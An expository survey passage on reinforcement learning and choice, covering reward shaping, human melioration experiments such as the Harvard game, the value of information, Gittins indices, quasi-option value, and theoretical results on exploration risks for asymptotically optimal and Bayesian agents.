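| Stay | 3 | 47.61 | 52.9 | −2.29 |
| Go to Spring | 10 | 9 | 52.9 | −33.9 |
| Go to Ridge | −2 | 54.9 | 52.9 | 0 |

The shaped reward is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state, minus the value of the current state. By the Bellman equation, this equals Q(s, a) − V(s), which is 0 for the best action and negative for any worse one. An agent that always chooses the action with the highest shaped reward therefore follows the best policy without looking ahead.

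A designer who knows these values has already solved the problem, but in practice the potential is an estimate. *Truncated Horizon Policy Search* (Sun, Bagnell and Boots, 2018) bounds the loss that an error in this estimate can cause. If the estimate is off by ε, an agent that looks one step ahead can lose on the order of γε/(1 − γ), which is 9ε when γ is 0.9. Looking k steps ahead reduces the possible loss to the order of γᵏε/(1 − γᵏ), or about half of ε for ten steps. Looking further ahead can thus partly substitute for a better estimate, and vice versa.

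A poor policy can still supply useful estimates of long-run value. *Heuristic-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Cheng, Kolobov and Swaminathan, 2021) gives an example with ten states in a row, where the agent starts near the left end. With the discount factor γ at 0.9, the agent should always go right, accepting a small loss on the way. Halving γ makes the problem easier to solve but the solution short-sighted. Adding estimates of later value from an agent that moved at random recovered the best policy at the halved γ. The random agent did even worse from the starting state than the short-sighted one, but its estimated values followed the same trend as the true ones. Estimates from the short-sighted policy did not recover the best policy at the same γ.

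Wiewiora proved that, for several common learning methods, shaping has the same effect as adding the potentials to the learner's initial value estimates. So a potential is a first guess about where the rewards are, and an agent that wanted high potential for its own sake would be mistaking value for reward.

The guarantee also holds only if the history has no cut-off. *On the Sample Efficiency of Abstractions and Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (2024) notes that if the history stops after H steps, the potential of the last state doesn't cancel, and which state comes last depends on the policy. If the invented world ended after two steps, the potentials in the table would still send the agent to Ridge for rewards of −2 and −2, when it could have had 3 at Home and then 10 in Spring. The leftover potential is helpful when the world continues and only the agent's planning stops after two steps,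 because it stands in for the later rewards that its plan doesn't reach.

Extending the method also requires care. According to *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025), researchers in 2015 proposed a way to convert any extra reward into a potential-based one, but others showed in 2022 that the conversion can change the best policy.

### Rewards for planners with limited foresight

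If an agent can't find the best policy for its designer's goal, the designer may do better by giving it a reward that has a different best policy. *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* (Sorg, Singh and Lewis, 2010) tested this on a simulated bird looking for worms in three dead-end corridors. A worm lies at the end of one corridor, and when the bird eats it, a new one appears at the end of another. The designer wants the bird to eat as many worms as possible, so the true reward is 1 per worm and 0 otherwise.

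The bird sometimes has to look eight steps ahead to find a route to the worm. If it looks less far ahead, every move from some positions seems to lead to nothing, so it moves at random. The researchers added a bonus for taking actions that the bird hadn't recently taken from the same place, then searched for the best balance between this bonus and the reward for eating. The bonus made the bird search the corridors systematically. At intermediate planning depths it ate many more worms, and in some cases it did at least as well as a bird that could look two steps further but had only the reward for eating. The bonus didn't help at depth 0, where the bird doesn't plan, or at depth 8 and above, where the reward for eating already produces the best behaviour.

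The effect was larger when the bird could plan ahead without limit but could see the worm only when standing on it. With the true reward, it ate about one worm every 116,000 steps, far worse than the one every 167 or so it would get by moving at random. With the altered reward, it ate about one every 13 steps. A planner that also tracked the worm's possible locations ate about one every 9. The best altered reward weighted the bonus for neglected actions nearly seven times as heavily as the reward for eating.

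The researchers still measured success in worms and changed only the reward that guided the bird, so these results don't show that the true reward was wrong. A follow-up by Sorg, Singh and Lewis, *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent*, let the agent adjust its guiding reward from experience. In the new version, a bird that looked six steps ahead didn't need the adjustment. Birds with less foresight also came close to the best possible result when the reward had a separate adjustable number for every combination of observation and action.

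The Bellman equation explains why such a flexible reward can do this. If we give each act any score C we like and set its reward to C minus the discounted best score in the next state, a full planner using those rewards will recover the scores C. The right rewards can therefore produce any ranking of acts, even for a planner with a false model of the world, but someone has to find them. When Sorg and colleagues gave the bird a map without walls between the corridors, learning took more than ten times as long.

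### Pollock's case against optimal plans

So far the standard has been the best policy, even for agents that can't find it. In *Against Optimality*, the philosopher John Pollock rejects that standard for any sophisticated agent in the real world. He argues that "optimality is not even well-defined outside of toy problems", using "toy problems" to mean small, isolated problems with few relevant actions and conditions.

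Pollock imagines an agent who has to move a ton of gold and a ton of silver in a one-ton truck. Taking both at once may damage the springs, but it has the highest expected value of any single trip, because the others leave half the cargo behind. Two separate trips would be better. Pollock concludes that agents should choose plans, and that an act is rational because it belongs to a good plan. Under the Bellman equation, however, the value of taking the gold alone includes the value of the state it leads to, where the truck is intact and the silver can be moved on a second trip. The example therefore counts against judging acts in isolation, but an agent can still choose them one at a time.

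Choosing between plans is harder, because an agent can nearly always extend a plan. Suppose an office robot must deliver a document to either of two offices, and the first is easier to reach. Delivering to the second office and then recharging the battery may be worth more than just delivering to the first. But delivering to the first and then recharging is worth still more, and adding another errand would improve on that. If a rational agent could adopt a plan only when no competing plan was better, it could hardly ever adopt one.

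No further errands can be added to a plan that covers the rest of an agent's existence. Pollock accepts that comparing such "universal plans" by expected value seems plausible, but says that no real agent could construct one. An agent that distinguished only 300 yes-or-no features of its situation would have to plan for 2³⁰⁰ situations, or about 10⁹⁰, which is far more than the estimate he cites of 10⁷⁸ elementary particles in the universe.

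Pollock proposes what he calls "locally global planning". The agent makes small plans for particular goals and merges those it has adopted into a master plan M, which covers far fewer situations than a universal plan. It then judges any change C by how much it would add to the expected value of the whole:

marginal expected value of C = EV(M with the change) − EV(M).

If the result is positive, the agent makes the change and keeps looking for others. This differs from satisficing, the economist Herbert Simon's term for accepting the first option that is good enough. On Pollock's account, a satisficer stays content with that option, while Pollock's agent replaces it as soon as it finds a better one. A change can also involve several plans at once. The truck driver may have to drop the single trip and add the two separate trips in one step, because any one of these changes alone could make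 things worse.

The claim that optimal plans are undefined is convincing for plans that cover only part of an agent's life, such as one delivery, but much weaker for whole policies. With finitely many states and acts and a discount factor below 1, a best policy always exists, however hard it is to find. Some worlds have no best policy, such as those where waiting one more step always yields a little more, but being able to run another errand doesn't put Pollock's office robot in such a world. His main objection to universal plans is that agents can't construct them.

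Size alone doesn't always make the best plan impossible to find either, as one of Pollock's own examples shows. There are 300 blocks on a table, each with a button that costs $2 to press. Removing a block earns $100. Half the blocks are likely to be greasy, and a press removes a greasy block only one time in ten. The agent gets 300 chances to press a button, and can pay $1 between presses to look at the table. A complete policy would have to cover more than 10⁷⁴⁴ states of knowledge, yet people quickly see that they should press each button once and never look. According to Pollock, this is because they need to consider only the states their chosen plan could lead to.

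The best policy can be a useful standard even when nobody can find it. Sun and colleagues derived a bound on an agent's loss relative to the best policy, and used it to show how foresight reduces that loss. Sorg and colleagues define a more modest ideal, the "boundedly optimal" agent, as the best that a designer could build within given limits on computation and design. They add that finding the best settings for such an agent is usually intractable, so they approximated them by search. This difficulty supports Pollock's view of how agents should plan, but optimality can still be used to judge the results.

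Pollock's rule also needs some account of how long to think before acting. Suppose Home gave a reward of 1 per step instead of 3, so that with γ at 0.9, staying there was worth 10. An agent that thought of Spring first would find that going there added 9 to the value of its master plan. Under the rule, it could adopt that plan and switch later if it found a better one. But from Spring it couldn't switch to Ridge, which is worth 52.9. It could spend as many as 14 steps at Home working out that Ridge was better and still do better than by leaving for Spring at once.

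## Experiments on people who choose between local and overall payoff

The calculations so far assumed an agent that knows the reward for each act and where the act leads. People usually have to learn both from experience. To study how they do this, psychologists have asked them to choose repeatedly between two buttons. One button always gives the larger immediate reward, but pressing it lowers the later rewards from both.

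### The Harvard game

Sims, Neth and colleagues (2013), in *Melioration as Rational Choice*, ran a version of this task called the Harvard game. Each press pays either 2 cents or nothing. If n of the player's last ten presses were on the long-run button, the chances of a payment on the next press are

long-run button: (2/3) × (n/10)

tempting button: 1/3 + (2/3) × (n/10).

| Long-run presses among the last ten | Chance on the long-run button | Chance on the tempting button | Average for a player who keeps to this mix |
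| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0% | 33% | 33% |
| 5 | 33% | 67% | 50% |
| 10 | 67% | 100% | 67% |

Pressing the tempting button once instead of the long-run button raises the chance of a payment on that press by 1/3. But it also lowers n by 1 for each of the next ten presses, which takes 1/15 off the chance of a payment each time, whichever button the player chooses. The total loss is 10/15, or 2/3. Neth, Sims and Gray (2006) give the same figures for the gain and the loss in *Melioration Dominates Maximization*.

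The best policy is therefore to press the long-run button until the last five presses, when the tempting button is better because most of the losses it causes would come after the game ends. Heavy discounting could also justify pressing the tempting button, since the later losses add up to less than 1/3 if the discount factor is below about 0.87 per press. But Sims and colleagues paid participants at the end of the session, so winning a cent sooner didn't mean receiving it sooner.

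### What people chose

Herrnstein and colleagues describe an earlier experiment that used waiting time instead of chance. Each press of either key earned 2 cents, and the subjects had ten minutes to earn as much as they could. The wait after one key was always two seconds shorter than after the other, but both waits grew as the quicker key's share of the last ten choices rose. Someone who always chose the quicker key would earn 67% as much as someone who always chose the slower one. None of the 17 subjects maximised their earnings. All but one chose the quicker key more often, and more than 40% chose it at least nine times out of ten.

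Richard Herrnstein took findings like these, from animals as well as people, as evidence that the theory of rational choice was incomplete. In *Rational Choice Theory*, he proposed that behaviour settles where all the options in use yield the same average reward, even if another mix would yield more. The caviar eater who ends up enjoying both foods equally has reached such a point.

Herrnstein and colleagues then tried six procedures to find out when people meliorate and when they maximise. People came closer to maximising when payoffs depended on fewer of their past choices. On a scale from 0 for melioration to 1 for the best mix, 64 people averaged 0.81 when payoffs depended on their last six choices, but 0.67 when they depended on the last 20. With the longer history, each choice has a smaller effect on any one later payoff, so the effect is harder to notice.

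People chose the tempting side about 30% of the time when their choices changed the value of each coin, but almost 80% of the time when their choices changed how long each coin took to arrive. The screen showed coin values as numbers, but people had to judge the delays for themselves.

In the last experiment, Herrnstein and colleagues gave hints to some participants in a game with delays. Each group had 12 people.

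| Hint | Tempting choices in the final third of the session |
| --- | --- |
| None | 86% |
| Repeated choices may change the speed of one or both options | 73% |
| One named option speeds up both, and the other slows both down | 40% |

Even with the strongest hint, only three of the 12 participants came close to maximising. People who got the weaker hint chose the tempting option 58% of the time in the first two-thirds of the session and 73% in the last third, so experience seems to have weakened the hint's effect. Some of those who went against their instructions said they hadn't fully believed them. The strongest hint also left out how large the effects were, so a participant could believe it fully and still think that saving two seconds now was worth the later delay.

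Sims and colleagues gave no hints. Their 12 students each made 800 choices and picked the long-run button 46.4% of the time. They earned $7.72 on average, compared with an expected $10.67 for always choosing the long-run button and $5.33 for always choosing the tempting one. Seven had a statistically significant bias toward the tempting button and three toward the long-run button. The group didn't improve significantly during the session, although two people clearly moved toward the long-run button.

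### What a rational learner would have believed

Judged by someone who knows the payoff formulas, most of these students chose badly. Sims and colleagues argue that this is the wrong test, because the students didn't know the formulas. They built a Bayesian learner, a program that starts with a probability for each possible explanation and updates these probabilities as evidence comes in. The learner had to work out three things:

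- How many past choices affect the payoffs. It started with every number from zero to ten equally likely.
- Which sequences of past choices are equivalent. Ten choices between two buttons can form 1,024 sequences, and the learner didn't know that only the number of long-run choices affects the next payoff. It assumed that a new sequence would probably behave like some group of sequences it had already met, but it could also start a new group.
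- How often each button pays for each group of sequences. It started with all probabilities equally likely.

The researchers gave the learner each participant's choices and payments in turn and had it predict the average payoff of 11 policies, ranging from always pressing the tempting button to always pressing the long-run button. For about half the participants, the data from 400 presses led the learner to rank the policies backwards. It predicted the highest average payoff for always pressing the tempting button and the lowest for always pressing the long-run button.

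This can happen because the tempting button's benefit is much easier to see than its harm. For any given recent history, choosing it raises the chance of a win on that press by 1/3. The harm is spread over ten later presses, lowering the chance of a win by 1/15 on each, and random wins and losses obscure it. For roughly the first 200 presses, the learner's most probable explanation was that past choices had no effect, in which case the tempting button would be better.

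The more strongly a participant's experience favoured the long-run button, the more often they tended to press it over the next 100 trials, with a correlation between 0.5 and 0.9 for most of the session. Sims and colleagues conclude that someone can choose the tempting button while trying to maximise total reward, as their learner did. The choice alone therefore does not show that the person disregards the future.

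### How well the argument holds up

The sample was only twelve people, and the finding about misleading evidence rests on about six of them. The tendency to favour the tempting button is better established, because Neth and colleagues used the same payoffs with 30 people and 20 of them favoured it overall.

The learner's starting assumptions also matter. Sims and colleagues acknowledge that people tend to expect simple rising relationships and may keep a rough tally instead of considering every possible sequence, both of which would make this game easier. But even when the researchers gave the learner the assumption that only the number of long-run choices mattered, it needed several thousand presses to learn the payoffs accurately.

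The participants also had information that the learner didn't use. According to the instructions, they could win between about $5 and $11. Payment on every press would have totaled $16, so winning $11 meant being paid on about 69% of presses. The participants were paid on about 48%. Anyone keeping track could have suspected halfway through that a better policy existed, without knowing what it was.

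The most serious limitation is that the analysis takes each person's choices as given, although those choices determined what the person could learn. Sims and colleagues tried to address this by having the learner make its own choices in the game, but the learner also came to favour the tempting button. When it pressed the two buttons at random and equally often, it needed more than 20,000 presses to learn that the long-run button was better, which would take a person almost 24 hours. Pressing the long-run button at random 75% of the time didn't help, because the occasional tempting press was then rewarded almost every time.

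But the learner did much better when it repeated its previous choice three times out of four. It could then learn the game in about as many presses as the participants had. Pressing the buttons at random with equal probability keeps n between 3 and 7 about 89% of the time, so the learner gets little data on what happens when it sticks to one button. Repeating choices produces longer runs, which provide that data.

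A player could also find the better button with a deliberate test, pressing one button 100 times and then the other 100 times. The player would ignore the first ten presses of each run, because their payoffs would still depend on earlier choices. Of the remaining 90 presses in each run, about 60 would pay on the long-run button and about 30 on the tempting one. Chance would very rarely hide a gap that large. The test would take a quarter of the session, but the player would earn almost as much during it as by mixing the buttons equally.

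Sims and colleagues reply that nothing in the game suggests to players that long runs would help. But following a policy for a while is a natural way to learn its payoff. Their analysis is good evidence that many participants drew reasonable conclusions from what they had seen, but weaker evidence that they had gathered information sensibly. Whether they had depends on how much a rational agent should explore.

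The analysis also applies less directly to Herrnstein and colleagues' experiments, where every choice earned money and only the delay or the coin value varied. People there didn't have to distinguish a small effect from random wins and losses, so the figure of 20,000 presses doesn't apply to them.

Part of the disagreement arises because melioration is vague. *The active time model of concurrent choice* (2024) points out that the theory doesn't specify the period over which people compare local rates of reward. If a player had just completed the two runs of 100 presses and compared each button's average payoff over all 200, the long-run button would have the higher average, and melioration would lead them to choose it. Over short periods, or with frequent switching, the same rule favours the tempting button.

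### Feedback, cues and practice

If ignorance is the main problem, better information should help. Neth and colleagues tested this by interrupting some players every ten presses to show them a forecast. It showed how much they could expect to win, over either the next 20 presses or the rest of the session, if they continued as they were and if they followed the best policy. It didn't show what that policy was.

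Players chose the long-run button 37.8% of the time without a forecast, 46.3% with the 20-press forecast and 55.2% with the forecast for the whole session. These differences weren't statistically significant with ten people in each group, but a few people did seem to benefit. Three of the ten who saw the whole-session forecast favoured the long-run button overall, compared with one of the ten who saw none. People who found the best policy rarely abandoned it.

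In an earlier experiment, the same researchers gave some players feedback on their last ten presses, but the feedback failed. Ten presses are too few to show that the tempting button lowers the overall payoff. A player who switches completely to that button gains 10/3 payments over the first ten presses and loses only 3, because much of the loss comes later. Over 20 presses, the player gains 20/3 and loses 29/3.

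Neth and colleagues also simulated a simple learner that credits each payment to a certain number of recent choices. When it credited only the latest choice, it quickly learned to meliorate. It had to credit at least the latest five or six to learn the best policy reliably. Even with eight, it took more than 200 presses for 80% of the simulated learners to find the best policy, and about 10% never did. The human players' decisions to stay or switch depended mainly on the last one or two payments. The researchers suggest that limited working memory may prevent people from connecting a choice with its later effects.

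More practice and clearer payoffs can help people maximise their overall payoff. *A Re-examination of Melioration and Rational Choice* (Tunney and Shanks, 2002) found that people did so when their choices changed the size of the payoffs, but meliorated, choosing the better local payoff, when their choices changed the probability. Even then, people could learn to do better after practising without rewards. *Individuals' insight into intrapersonal externalities* (Stillwell and Tunney, 2012) reports that people in the 2002 experiments needed around 1,000 trials and regular feedback on how they compared with the best possible result.

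Cues can help by showing players what they would otherwise have to remember. In *Short-term gains, long-term pains*, Gureckis and Love (2009) found that people resisted short-term rewards better when on-screen cues matched the hidden state of the game. For example, a row of lights could show how many of the last ten choices were for the long-run option. Herrnstein and colleagues had less success with an arrow that showed the recent mix of choices, perhaps because they didn't explain what it meant.

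More information can also make choices worse. In *You don't want to know what you're missing* (Otto and Love, 2010), 78 people made 250 choices each. The tempting option paid 20 points more immediately, but choosing it reduced later payoffs by a total of 70. After each choice, some also saw what the other option would have paid.

| Information about the other option | Long-run choices |
| --- | --- |
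| None | 49% |
| True payoff | 21% |
| False payoff that made the long-run option look 5 points better | 90% |

People who saw the true figures were shown repeatedly that the tempting option paid more at that moment, but not how choosing it affected later payoffs. Of these people, 19% tried the long-run option once and never chose it again. Those who saw false figures did well because the option that looked better at that moment was also better overall. Otto and Love reproduced these results with a single learning rule that used both the received and the missed payoffs, so they saw no need to assume a separate impulsive system.

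Stillwell and Tunney instead made the later penalty visible. In their simplified game, the tempting button gave 10 points and the long-run button gave 5. Each press used 1 + 2s units of a 150-unit budget, where s was the share of tempting presses among the last ten, and the session ended when the budget ran out. Always pressing the long-run button earned 750 points, while always pressing the tempting one earned 530. The best possible score was 765, which required switching to the tempting button near the end.

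Across two experiments, 97 people played eight sessions each. By the last session, most chose the long-run button for most of the game and then switched. Paying them by the point instead of a flat fee made no detectable difference to their choices. If people simply preferred immediate points, making the later losses easier to see shouldn't have changed their behaviour this much. The result better supports the explanation that people in the harder games hadn't understood those losses.

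The successful players didn't need a full understanding either. They learned that a tempting press usually raises the cost of the next press. Some wrongly thought that it always does, but even that rule was good enough to guide their choices. Suppose someone presses the tempting button 20 times and then the long-run button three times. One more tempting press leaves the cost at 2.4 units, because it replaces an older tempting press in the last ten. Players who did well were more likely to predict a rise to 2.6.

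### Impatience

Herrnstein and colleagues tested whether impatience, as well as ignorance, might explain people's choices. They had 64 people play a game with delays in two versions. In the first, each coin added a cent to players' earnings, so they wanted coins to fall quickly. In the second, each coin took a cent away, so they wanted coins to fall slowly. Choosing the faster coin now made later coins slower, which hurt players in the first version but helped them in the second. If impatience drew people to the faster coin, they should have done better in the second version. They did slightly better, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance.

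Differences between people are also hard to interpret. Stillwell and Tunney cite a 2002 study in which patients recovering in drug clinics chose the tempting option more often than other people. In a 2012 study, people who scored higher on impulsivity did the same. Sims and colleagues suggest that impulsive people may care just as much about later payoffs but switch buttons more erratically. In their simulations, erratic switching made the game much harder to learn.

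In *Time matters*, Jäger and Rüsseler (2025) studied how people's feelings predict such choices. In their first experiment, 35 students saw one of three symbols at a time and decided whether to gamble on it. Two symbols lost 15 points nine times out of ten, and the third won 15 points nine times out of ten. One of the losing symbols became less likely to appear each time the player gambled on it and more likely each time the player passed. Repeatedly gambling on it, despite the losses, could therefore raise the winning symbol's chance of appearing from 29% at the start to 48%. The students played once without knowing this and again after the researchers explained it.

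Before some of their choices, the students rated how they felt, how they expected to feel right after the outcome, and how they expected to feel about their final score. All three ratings helped predict whether they would gamble. When the students had to accept losses for a later benefit, they relied more on how they expected to feel right after the outcome. In a second experiment, where players had to give up immediate gains instead, their expected feelings about the final score mattered more. This suggests that an immediate loss may be harder to accept than a missed gain, even when both lead to a better total.

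Some of Herrnstein and colleagues' participants provide more direct evidence of a gap between knowing the best policy and following it. Several who had received a hint could describe a reasonable version of the policy at the end of the session, although they had gone against it on more than a quarter of their late choices. They may have worked it out only in the last few minutes, or known it and still given in to the shorter wait. Sims and colleagues accept that their results can't settle whether smoking is rational, since many smokers already know what it will do to their health.

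## Exploring regions whose utility is unknown

A player of the Harvard game could have compared the two buttons by pressing each one a hundred times. This test risked little because no press did lasting harm. Exploring is harder to justify when the agent must give up more to do it or can't undo it. An agent may know exactly how much it values every reward, but not which rewards a new region will give. It then has to decide whether finding out is worth what it would give up.

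### The value of information

Information helps an agent only if it could change what the agent does. The value of information is therefore the difference between two expected utilities:

value of information = expected utility of observing first and then choosing − expected utility of the best choice without observing.

If the information is free, this can't be negative, because the agent can always ignore what it learns.

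Suppose a known region gives a utility of 3 per step. An unknown region gives 8 per step forever with probability p, and 0 forever otherwise. With a discount factor of 0.9, the known region is worth 30, a good unknown region 80 and a bad one 0. If p is 0.2 and the agent can't come back, entering the unknown region is worth 0.2 × 80 = 16, so the agent should stay in the known one. If someone first told the agent which kind of region it was facing, it would enter only a good one. Its expected utility would then be 0.2 × 80 + 0.8 × 30 = 40, so the information is worth 40 − 30 = 10.

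Often nobody can tell the agent, and it has to enter to find out. If it can return after one step, a bad region costs it a single step's reward, and entering is worth

80p + (1 − p) × 0.9 × 30 = 27 + 53p.

This exceeds 30 when p is above 3/53, or about 0.057. The agent should try a region that has a 94% chance of having no utility, because it risks losing 3 for a chance to gain 50. If the agent can't return, entering is worth only 80p, so entering is better only when p is above 0.375.

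A more patient agent should explore more, but only where it can turn back. When it can return, the threshold is 3(1 − γ)/(8 − 3γ), which falls to about 0.006 when γ is 0.99. When it can't return, the threshold is 0.375 at every discount factor, because the agent is comparing 8p per step forever with 3 per step forever.

Both thresholds also depend on how bad a bad region is. If it yielded −100 per step instead of 0, p would have to exceed 0.67 for an agent that could leave after one step and 0.95 for one that couldn't.

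### The Gittins index

An agent that faces several unknown regions also has to decide which to try first. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2019) quotes the statistician Peter Whittle on the simplest problem of this kind, which he wrote had exhausted Allied analysts so badly that someone suggested dropping it over Germany as intellectual sabotage.

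In the 1970s, John Gittins solved the problem for independent options. His method gives each option a number, now called its Gittins index, and the best policy is always to choose the option with the highest index. The index compares the option with a steady reward that the agent could switch to at any time and keep forever. It is the size of reward at which the agent would be indifferent between switching immediately and trying the option first.

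For the unknown region in the example, a payment of λ per step is worth 10λ. The agent is indifferent when

10λ = 80p + (1 − p) × 9λ,

so the index is 80p/(1 + 9p). When p is 0.2, the index is 5.7, although the region pays only 1.6 per step on average. The difference reflects the agent's freedom to leave if the region turns out to be bad.

Now a second unknown region is added, which yields 6 with probability 0.5 and otherwise 0. Its average is higher, at 3, but its index is lower, at 5.5, so the agent should start with the first unknown region. With the known region as a fallback, that order is worth 47.3 and the reverse order 46.9.

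The rule works only if options don't change while the agent is elsewhere, if trying one reveals nothing about the others, and if the agent can switch freely. The Harvard game breaks the first condition, because pressing one button changes the reward from the other. A region that the agent can't leave breaks the third.

### Waiting for news

Economists studied irreversible choices about wild land, which a developer can build on but can't restore. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) introduced the idea now called quasi-option value, and Claude Henry developed it in the same year. The OECD defines it as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. Quasi-option value requires uncertainty, irreversibility and a chance to learn more.

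Suppose p is 0.5, and the agent can't leave the unknown region once it enters. Entering immediately is worth 40, and staying in the known region forever is worth 30. But if the agent will hear next step what the region pays, waiting is worth

3 + 0.9 × (0.5 × 80 + 0.5 × 30) = 52.5.

The agent should wait, even though entering would look better than staying if the agent ignored the coming news. Waiting is better unless p exceeds 0.857.

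The quasi-option value is the difference between the value of waiting with the news and the value of waiting without it. An agent that waited one step and learned nothing would then enter, for a total of 3 + 0.9 × 40 = 39. The news adds 13.5. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, distinguishes this quantity from the value of information for the whole decision. Here that value is 12.5, because an agent that expected no news would have entered immediately for 40 instead of waiting for 39.

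The argument for waiting depends on how the news arrives. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, points out that Arrow and Fisher assumed it would come with time, whether or not anyone developed the land. If the agent can learn only by entering, it gains nothing by waiting. The example gives these thresholds for entering immediately:

| How the agent learns what the region pays | It can return after one step | It can't return |
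| --- | --- | --- |
| Only by entering | 0.057 | 0.375 |
| By entering, or from news that arrives next step anyway | 0.375 | 0.857 |

Irreversibility and outside news each make the agent more reluctant to enter. An agent in the top right cell should look for a way to move to another cell. For example, when p is 0.5, it should pay up to 15 for a scout to report on the region before it commits.

### Why some agents must try everything

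These calculations all need a value for p. An agent that knows little about the world may have no good estimate, so researchers have looked for policies that eventually succeed in whatever world the agent finds itself. One standard of success is asymptotic optimality. Let h be the agent's history up to step t. Let V*(h) be the value of the best policy from that point on, and V(h) the value of the agent's own policy, both scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if

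V*(h) − V(h) → 0 as t → ∞

with probability 1 in every computable environment, meaning one whose probabilities a program could calculate to any desired precision. Weak asymptotic optimality requires only that the average gap over all steps so far approach 0, so the agent may keep making mistakes if they become rare enough.

In 2019, Cohen and colleagues described Inq, the first agent to meet the strong standard in every computable environment. Inq is more likely to explore when it expects to learn more, as measured by how much its probabilities for different environments would change. It considers "expeditions" of every length, because it can learn some facts only by exploring for many steps in a row. Inq starts with a finite amount to learn, so its probability of exploring falls towards 0. It can still keep exploring forever, just as an agent that explores with probability 1/t at step t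 explores infinitely often.

A year later, Cohen and colleagues proved that agents that meet either standard are in danger. Their theorem assumes "No Heaven", meaning that no course of action in the agent's actual environment leads to nearly maximal reward forever. An agent that had found such a course of action could safely stop exploring.

The first step is to show that a strongly asymptotically optimal agent must try everything. Suppose an agent has pressed a red button ten times with poor results and never presses it again, though it often has the chance. Its experience fits the real environment, but it fits equally well a second environment that behaves identically until the eleventh press and then pays the maximum reward forever. The best policy in the second environment has a value of 1, because it presses the button once more. The agent never does, so it gets what it would get in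 the real environment, where the No Heaven assumption keeps its value below 1. The gap between the two values never closes, and because the second environment is computable, the agent isn't strongly asymptotically optimal.

To meet the standard, the agent must press the button an eleventh time. By the same argument, it must then press a twelfth time, and so on without end. The argument applies to any finite, computable course of action that starts from a recognisable situation that keeps recurring.

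The second step concerns events that the agent could cause. Cohen and colleagues count an event as accessible infinitely often if, in a situation that keeps recurring, some course of action would cause it with at least some fixed probability ε. The agent will keep trying that course of action, and the chance that the event still hasn't happened after N separate tries is at most (1 − ε)ᴺ. If ε is 1%, this bound is about 1 in 23,000 after a thousand tries, and it approaches 0 as the tries continue. So with probability 1, any event either happens or becomes inaccessible. The conclusion is slightly weaker for weakly optimal agents, because an event that never happens may remain accessible if the opportunities to cause it become rare enough.

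One such event is the agent's own destruction. Either something destroys the agent, or the agent becomes unable to cause its own destruction. The researchers call the second outcome incapacitation, since a real-world agent that couldn't destroy itself would probably have lost much of its power to act.

"Incapacitation" also covers some harmless cases. If the risk of destruction halved at every opportunity, it would eventually fall below any fixed ε, and destruction would count as inaccessible even though the agent had only become safer. Cohen and colleagues accept that destruction could become inaccessible for esoteric reasons. The theorem also gives no timescale for destruction or incapacitation. The result is still striking because asymptotic optimality is such a lenient standard that even an agent in a trap can meet it.

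Asymptotic optimality is dangerous because it requires success in every computable environment, including those where a course of action works only after a million failures. One author wondered as a child whether jumping from a great enough height would let him fly. He thought it unlikely and never tried it, though it bothered him that he might be missing something. An asymptotically optimal agent with repeated chances to jump would eventually have to try it.

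### Bayesian agents stop exploring

A Bayes-optimal agent maximises expected discounted reward, given its current probabilities for the possible environments. It doesn't have to try everything, because it can decide that a possibility is too unlikely to be worth testing.

Cohen and colleagues show this with two actions and a discount factor of 0.9. The safe action always gives a reward of 0.5. The second action gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on, or gives 0 forever. The agent initially assigns probability 1/2 to the second action always giving 0, and 1/4 to it giving 1 from the beginning. It spreads the remaining 1/4 over all later starting steps, with later ones less likely.

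On the same scale from 0 to 1, always choosing the safe action has a value of 0.5. Suppose the agent tries the other action once at the start and returns to the safe one if it fails. The value is then

0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.5875,

so the Bayes-optimal agent must explore early on.

Now suppose it tries the uncertain action at step 100 and gets nothing. That rules out every starting step up to 100, and the probability that the action never pays rises to 102/103. Another try would have a value of at most

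(102/103) × 0.45 + (1/103) × 1 ≈ 0.455,

which is less than 0.5. The agent learns nothing more about the uncertain action while it takes the safe one, so it has no reason to explore again at any later step.

If the uncertain action starts yielding 1 per step at step 150, the agent will still get only 0.5 per step. The gap never closes, so the agent isn't asymptotically optimal. But it thought the chance of missing anything was below 1%, and each failed test would have lost it a tenth of the value it could count on. The researchers consider it reasonable for such an agent to stop exploring when the risk is no longer worth it.

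How well this works depends on the probabilities the agent starts with. Aryal, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, tested this with two slot-machine arms. One gave a reward of 1 on 70% of pulls and the other on 30%. In a risky world, the 70% arm also had a small chance of losing 1,000 on each pull. They compared Bayesian agents with an "infra-Bayesian" agent, which did not assign a probability to the world being risky and chose the arm with the better worst case.

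| Share of worlds that were risky | Agent | Runs with a catastrophe | Median regret |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 99% | Worst-case agent | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian that expected 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian that expected 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Worst-case agent | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian that expected 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

The Bayesian figures are for agents that always chose the arm they currently rated higher. In risky worlds, worst-case reasoning gave no advantage when the Bayesian agent had the right expectations. It helped only when those expectations were badly wrong. In mostly safe worlds, it led to much higher regret. Each pull of the worse arm there adds 0.4 to regret on average, so the worst-case agent's median regret of 39.6 means that it typically pulled that arm 99 times, while the Bayesian agent did so once.

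Worst-case reasoning also needs limits on what could happen. The agent had to consider only two kinds of world, and one arm was harmless in both. If every option might be disastrous, the agent can't choose by comparing worst cases.

### Exploring through a mentor

A learner can't avoid every trap on its own. In Kosoy's example, action *a* was safe and action *b* led into a trap, but Kosoy adds a second environment where the roles are swapped. A learner can't tell which environment it is in without acting, so every learner must do badly in at least one. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) calls this the "Heaven or Hell" problem. To solve it, the agent needs outside knowledge, which could come from a mentor who already knows which actions are dangerous.

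Cohen and colleagues designed an agent called Mentee that leaves all deliberate exploration to a mentor. It assigns probabilities to possible environments and possible mentor policies. At each step, it estimates how much it would learn by watching the mentor act for various lengths of time. The more it expects to learn, the more likely it is to let the mentor choose the next action. When it doesn't defer to the mentor, it takes the action with the highest expected reward given its current beliefs.

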